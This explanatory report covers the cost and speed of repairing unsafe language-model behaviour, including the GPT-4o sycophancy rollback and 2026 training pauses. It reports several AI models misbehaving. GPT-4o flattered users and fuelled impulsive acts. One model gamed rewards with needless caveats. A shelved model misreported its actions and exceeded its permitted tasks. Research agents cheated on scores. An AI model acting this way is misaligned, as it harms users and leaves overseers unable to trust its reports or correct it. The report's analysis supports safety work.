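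Some tasks can be checked only in part. A unit test, for example, shows whether code produces the right output, but several solutions may pass and one may be much easier to maintain. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* gives the example of teaching a model to make good slides. A data vendor can build a copy of PowerPoint, but it may also need consultants and designers to write a rubric or grade sample presentations. People then spend their time defining a good answer instead of comparing answers. Huxiu reports that experts sometimes divide one task into more than 100 criteria.

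Grading with a rubric can still save money, because a model can apply the same rubric to every new answer. But someone has to decide how much weight to give each criterion, and the grader has the same weaknesses as other model judges. Tone is especially hard to divide into separate checks. An answer to a grieving person can acknowledge the loss, offer practical help and avoid clichés but still sound cold.

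A grader can easily detect whether a model refused a request, but the developer has to decide whether it should have. Clear rules can settle many cases, as with OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards. For a borderline question about drugs or computer security, the right response depends on a judgement about risk and usefulness, so passing more coding or maths tasks is no evidence that the model refuses the right requests.

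### What laboratories spend on environments

Spending on reinforcement learning has grown quickly, but public figures don't show how much of it replaced human comparisons. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), a product head at Scale AI said in February 2026 that more than half of the company's training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. These are a vendor's rough estimates of its own work, and its total work may have grown enough that other kinds of data grew too.

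Figures for Anthropic's spending on RL environments vary widely. According to Barber and Denain, The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Wing VC, an investor, estimated in *RL Environments for Agentic AI* that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year, and expected laboratories' spending to grow three to five times into 2026. Even $90 million growing fivefold would reach $450 million, less than half the amount reportedly discussed. Neither figure establishes what Anthropic spent, because the $1 billion was a plan under discussion and Wing VC's figure is an outsider's estimate.

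EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes report that the six largest Chinese laboratories also spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies. That total covers several kinds of data, with no separate figure for environments.

Computing remains a much larger expense. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. They also cite an estimate from Mechanize, which builds training environments, that a lab spends about $2,400 on computing per task during training. A lab that buys a cheap task with a faulty grader can therefore waste more on computing than it saved on the purchase.

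## How do these costs affect the speed of safety fixes?

A developer that finds unsafe behaviour in a released model can fix it in several ways, most of which need no new human comparisons. The quickest fix takes hours but leaves the model itself unchanged, while replacing the base model takes months. Renewal costs affect safety mainly by influencing which fix the developer chooses. A repeat round of RLHF costs about $1.5 million in the earlier ledger, so the developer has good reason to try a smaller fix first.

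### From discovery to a released fix

The times in the table run from the decision to repair a fault until users have the corrected version, and they assume the developer has an established pipeline. They don't include the time it takes to notice the fault, reproduce it and work out how often it occurs.

| Repair | Time | Basis for the time | What it leaves unrepaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | Hours | GPT-4o, April 2025 | The model's underlying tendency |
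| Run-time filter | Hours to days | Estimate | The same, and the lack of a better answer |
| Return to the previous version | About a day | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Faults that the previous version shared |
| Small fine-tuning patch | Days | Estimate | The reward model, and forms of the fault outside the patch |
| New preference round | Weeks | Meta's chat models | Mistakes that labellers share, and dangerous knowledge |
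| New base model | Months | Estimate, based partly on Olmo 3 | Faults that the new model brings with it |

The system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer places before every conversation, so an edit works as soon as the servers have the new text. But the model's parameters stay the same, and the fault can reappear in situations the instruction doesn't cover. Companies that build on the model often write their own system prompts, so a correction to the chatbot's prompt may not reach their customers. A run-time filter that checks answers against the written rules can block a dangerous answer, but it doesn't train the model to give a better one.

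Going back to the previous version works only if the latest update introduced the fault, and it also takes away the update's improvements.

A small fine-tuning patch changes the model itself. Meta made such patches with DPO to deal with urgent safety and style problems in its chat characters. Nie and colleagues also had annotators rewrite poor replies, and a developer can pair each rewrite with the original and mark the rewrite as preferred. If a rewrite takes ten minutes, 2,000 of them take 333 hours, so 40 annotators could finish in little more than a working day. At the earlier price of $6 for ten minutes of a general rater's work, the rewrites would cost $12,000. Training might take a few hours and automated tests another day or two, so a patch could be ready within a week if the annotators are already available.

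The next round of policy training can undo the patch if the reward model still scores the unsafe answer above the safe one, especially when the developer restarts from an SFT model that never had the patch. The developer therefore needs to add the new comparisons to the reward model's training data too. A patch can also overcorrect, as DPO did in the earlier experiment with headings.

A new round of preference data corrects both the reward model and the policy. Meta released new versions of its chat models roughly every five weeks after launch. Some faults take several rounds to fix. For example, the rate at which Meta's models violated their characters' instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%, but this took the whole series of versions.

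Preference training can teach a model to withhold instructions for making a weapon, but the information may still be in the network, where someone can extract it with a jailbreak. Removing it more thoroughly may require a new base model trained on filtered text. Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days to train, and a developer also has to prepare the data beforehand and test the result. A new base model needs its own safety training, so the developer has to repeat any earlier patches.

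### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In one of the best-documented cases of a fault and its repair, an update made ChatGPT's GPT-4o model sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

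OpenAI has not published the real scores or their weights, but an example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a candid answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.2 on predicted user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the candid answer scores higher overall, 0.84 to 0.74. If its weight falls to 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.78 to 0.68. Policy training then makes flattery more common, even though the main signal still ranks the two answers correctly.

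Before release, offline tests, which run on stored questions, generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but none of the release tests specifically measured it. OpenAI had to choose between the test results and its experts' impressions, and it released the model.

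The A/B test was a weak check on this update because it relied partly on the same kind of evidence as the new reward signal. If people reward flattery with a thumbs-up, a model that learns from those ratings will also do well in a test that counts them. Averages can also hide rare harm. Suppose one user in 10,000 is in a state of mind that makes flattery dangerous. A test group of 100,000 would include about ten of these people, too few to noticeably affect the average. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and 50,000 of them would be at risk.

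OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. It then spent two days monitoring how people used the model, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

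In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, revise its training and system prompts, and let more users test models before release.

In its longer account on 2 May, OpenAI promised to change its release process. It would treat problems such as deception, hallucination and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results looked good. Until then, the safety tests that could block a release had mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, while tests for hallucination and deception had mainly been used to track progress. OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, add an optional early-access phase, and publish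 the known limitations of even small updates.

### What caused the delay

The faulty model was available to at least some users for about five days. OpenAI needed about two days to gather and interpret evidence from users, and about one more to restore the old version safely. It spent none of the five days collecting preference data or retraining.

The most important decision came before the release, when OpenAI already knew its testers had doubts. At the earlier price, a targeted check using 2,400 side-by-side ratings of which answer was more sycophantic would have cost $7,200, and 25 raters could have finished it in a day at five minutes per rating. OpenAI was already researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of its release process. The delay therefore came mainly from judgement and organisation rather than the cost of data.

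Training costs mattered more for the lasting fix than for the rollback. OpenAI was still working on longer-term improvements on 2 May, after it had restored the old model. If every earlier version had been equally sycophantic, OpenAI would have had no better model to restore, and would have had to rely on the system prompt to limit the problem until a retrained model was ready. OpenAI said it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, so the rollback may have removed only the sycophancy that the update added.

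### Pauses and a cancelled release in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly delayed training or access to models over safety concerns, in some cases before the public had used the model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, designed for long-running tasks, that failed in ways existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on those failures, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring before restoring limited access.

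In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company used the time to secure its training environments and extend its monitoring. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered evidence about the model's behavior from smaller runs.

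A pause like this can delay safety fixes as well as new abilities, because developers train both on the same systems. OpenAI reduced this problem by moving safety and alignment work to the more secure environments first.

The new monitoring also makes later updates more expensive. OpenAI estimates that it uses about 20% as much computing as generating the answers and actions it monitors. If generation accounts for 80% of a reinforcement learning run's computing, monitoring all of it adds about 16% to the computing bill. That would add roughly $10,000 to the $64,000 of policy training in the earlier ledger, and $2.3 million to a run as large as Beam's, at $2 per GPU-hour.

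OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September and resumed on 1 October after strengthening its defences and barring internet access, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports.

Anthropic's delays came more from the quality of its training tasks. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning run in February in which the model had begun to exploit its rewards, for example by adding unnecessary caveats to earn a reward intended for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits, and changed the environments. In Wolf and colleagues' simulation, policies that continued from an overoptimised checkpoint never recovered, so losing three days may have set Anthropic back less than trying to train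 the habits away.

By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April, it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month, rebuilt its review process and found problems in more than 10% of the environments. Automated monitors could flag suspicious tasks, but people had to decide whether each flag was right, and they sometimes dismissed correct ones. In the summer, Anthropic paused higher-risk environments for several weeks while it added a classifier to block dangerous actions. Automatic rewards save the cost of comparisons, but these delays show that checking the tasks can become the new bottleneck.

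To find out what such checks prevent, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating or could have. In simulations, this model behaved much worse than Anthropic's public models. This supports taking the time to repair the training signal, because patching one bad behaviour would not have addressed the cause.

In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, did not always accurately disclose what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to do. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites The New York Times as reporting that the model didn't meet OpenAI's safety standards.

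According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, the update had also made the model less "lazy" than earlier ones, and OpenAI planned to keep the base model and continue reinforcement learning. OpenAI therefore expects to lose only the release date and some post-training work. A new system prompt would have been quicker, but it is a poor fix for a model that misreports its own actions, because developers rely partly on those reports to check whether the fix works.

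OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts, but it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's results on tests for deception. The later decision is consistent with OpenAI's promise in 2025 to treat such problems as reasons to block a release. However, the evidence in 2026 may also have been much stronger, so the two cases don't prove that OpenAI had become more cautious.

The developers in these accounts needed time to secure their systems, check training tasks and gather evidence that a model was safe. None of the accounts attributes a delay to a shortage of human comparisons. But most of the pauses involved models that use tools and write code, and ordinary preference training for tone or refusals may be delayed for different reasons.

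### Automated research into safety fixes

Developers could save some of this time by having a model look for the fix. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports an Anthropic project that tested this on ten faults, including sycophancy, deception, jailbreaks and privacy violations.

For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program then tested the model on three to five public benchmarks. The agents shared their results and tried again. They could not copy answers from a stronger model, use test questions for training or keep a method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

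The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

A rise from 0.6 to 0.9, for example, closes 75% of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, which gives higher scores for consistent improvement. If a method closes 64% of the gap on one benchmark and 16% on another, the geometric mean is 32%, compared with an ordinary average of 40%. If it doesn't improve on one of them, its combined score is zero.

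The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the best method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

Each agent used about $4 of computing per hour, while Anthropic paid its human researchers $150 per hour. Five agents working for 48 hours therefore cost $960. About 150 half-hour training attempts, at $2 per GPU hour, add $150, which brings the total to roughly $1,100 per fault, not including the tests. The same 240 hours of human work would cost $36,000, although a skilled researcher might need far fewer hours.

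On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%. These figures exaggerate the agents' advantage because the agents' figure is for the best of many attempts, averaged over several runs, while the human figure is the average of six proposals. The best automated method was only 20% better than the best human one. The 28 researchers in the whole study had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not improve it after seeing results, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

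In a further experiment, closer to production work, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to repair all ten faults at once in an early checkpoint of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It tested more than 50 sets of training data over 60 hours. The best set had about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. Anthropic describes this as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure.

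That figure counts training examples, and production training has to cover many more than ten faults. The early checkpoint had also had some safety training. Claude Sonnet 5 chose its best attempt using the same kind of automated audit that produced the 65% score, so the score may be partly luck. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvement survives further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a developer would need to know before using such a patch early in a training pipeline.

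If these methods work in production, they would reduce only part of the staff cost. If staff spend a third of their time proposing and trying training methods, automating all of that work would save $300,000 of the $900,000 staff cost in the earlier ledger, or 15% of the $2 million round. People would still have to decide what counts as unsafe, build tests for it, check the results and approve the release. They would also have to check the agents, which cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance.

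The time saved might be worth more than the money saved, but only for faults with good tests. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy in April 2025, so an automated researcher would have had no score to improve. The study's sycophancy benchmarks measure only whether a model abandons the truth to agree with a user's stated belief, so a model could improve on them and still encourage someone's anger or an impulsive decision.

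*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns more generally that automated research on vaguely defined tasks that are hard for people to check can look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. The developer then wrongly believes the model is safe. Public benchmarks reduce this risk for well-understood faults, but they can't show whether they measure the right thing.

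### Is faster updating safer?

Expensive renewal can slow fixes and encourage developers to rely on patches outside the model. Suppose a fault causes h harmful answers a day. A filter arrives on day t₁ and stops a share s of them, and a retrained model removes the fault on day t₂. The total number of harmful answers is

$$h\left[t_1 + (1-s)(t_2 - t_1)\right]$$

Suppose a model gives 1,000 harmful answers a day, a filter stops 80% of them after the first day, and a retrained model is ready after 35 days. Users receive 7,800 harmful answers before the fix, compared with 35,000 without the filter. The filter is clearly worth having, but it also makes retraining harder to justify. A $1.5 million round run only to remove this fault costs about $4 for each harmful answer it prevents over a year without the filter, and about $21 with it. If the developer therefore doesn't retrain, the filtered model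 produces about 74,000 harmful answers in a year, about twice as many as the unfiltered model would have produced before a fix on day 35.

The best safety argument for cheaper training rounds is that they would make the permanent repair easier to justify. They would also help with faults that a filter can't correct, such as unnecessary refusals.

Cheap, frequent updates have a different risk, because some harms take longer to appear than the next update takes to train. Cursor can release a new checkpoint every five hours. If a problem such as emotional dependence takes 30 days to show up in the data, a developer at that speed could release 144 versions before seeing it. With saved checkpoints and a reliable test, the developer could repeatedly test the middle of the remaining range and find the faulty version in eight steps. But it might have to give up a month of other improvements.

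Rewarding long-term satisfaction, as OpenAI planned after the GPT-4o episode, doesn't remove this problem. To learn whether users are still satisfied after a month, a developer has to wait a month or predict the answer from early behaviour. A model that makes this prediction is another learned reward, which the policy can exploit.

The GPT-4o episode only partly supports the concern about rapid updates. A faulty signal reached users before OpenAI understood its effects, but the problem became clear within days, and a specific test could probably have caught it before release. A slower schedule without such a test might have produced the same fault a few weeks later. Meta's version 12 shows that a week of testing can catch some failures, although that version's drop in engagement was easier to measure than harm to a user's wellbeing.

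Cheaper training doesn't have to mean more frequent releases, because a developer can prepare a correction quickly and still spend time testing it. The most sensible policy is to prioritize narrow corrections of measurable faults and to release changes to the reward signals more slowly. Under that policy, the GPT-4o update would have been released more slowly, since it introduced a new reward signal along with several other changes. Narrow corrections still need tests for overcorrection, because a model that refuses every request would pass a test that checks only for unsafe answers.

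### Small developers and open-weight models

A small developer usually takes longer to discover a rare fault. If the fault occurs in one conversation in 100,000, a service with a million conversations a day will produce about ten examples daily. A service with 10,000 will produce about one every ten days, and someone still has to notice and report it.

Testing is also harder for small developers to afford. The earlier ledger includes $200,000 for red-teaming and expert safety tests, which is a tenth of the round's total cost for a large developer but possibly more than a small one's entire budget. Small developers may therefore benefit most from automated repair. In experiments by Chen and colleagues on models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters, each attempt needed one GPU for half an hour. Anthropic has published the software, so a small developer could try it on a known fault for about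 $1,100, as estimated above, plus the cost of tests.

A developer that publishes a model's weights, the parameters needed to run it, can't recall the copies people have downloaded. It can release a corrected version, but each operator has to install it. If 10,000 organisations run the faulty version and 30% of those still using it switch each month, about 1,200 would still be using it after six months. Organisations that have fine-tuned the old version also have to repeat that work on the new one, which gives them a reason to delay.

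Operators of open-weight models, however, don't have to wait for the original developer. The small models in Chen and colleagues' experiments came from other organisations, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, and the agents could retrain them because their weights were public. But an operator can also remove a model's safety training, or keep an old copy because it lacks the latest correction. So an open-weight developer has to do the expensive testing for abilities that would be dangerous if misused before release, because no later fix will reach the people most likely to misuse them.
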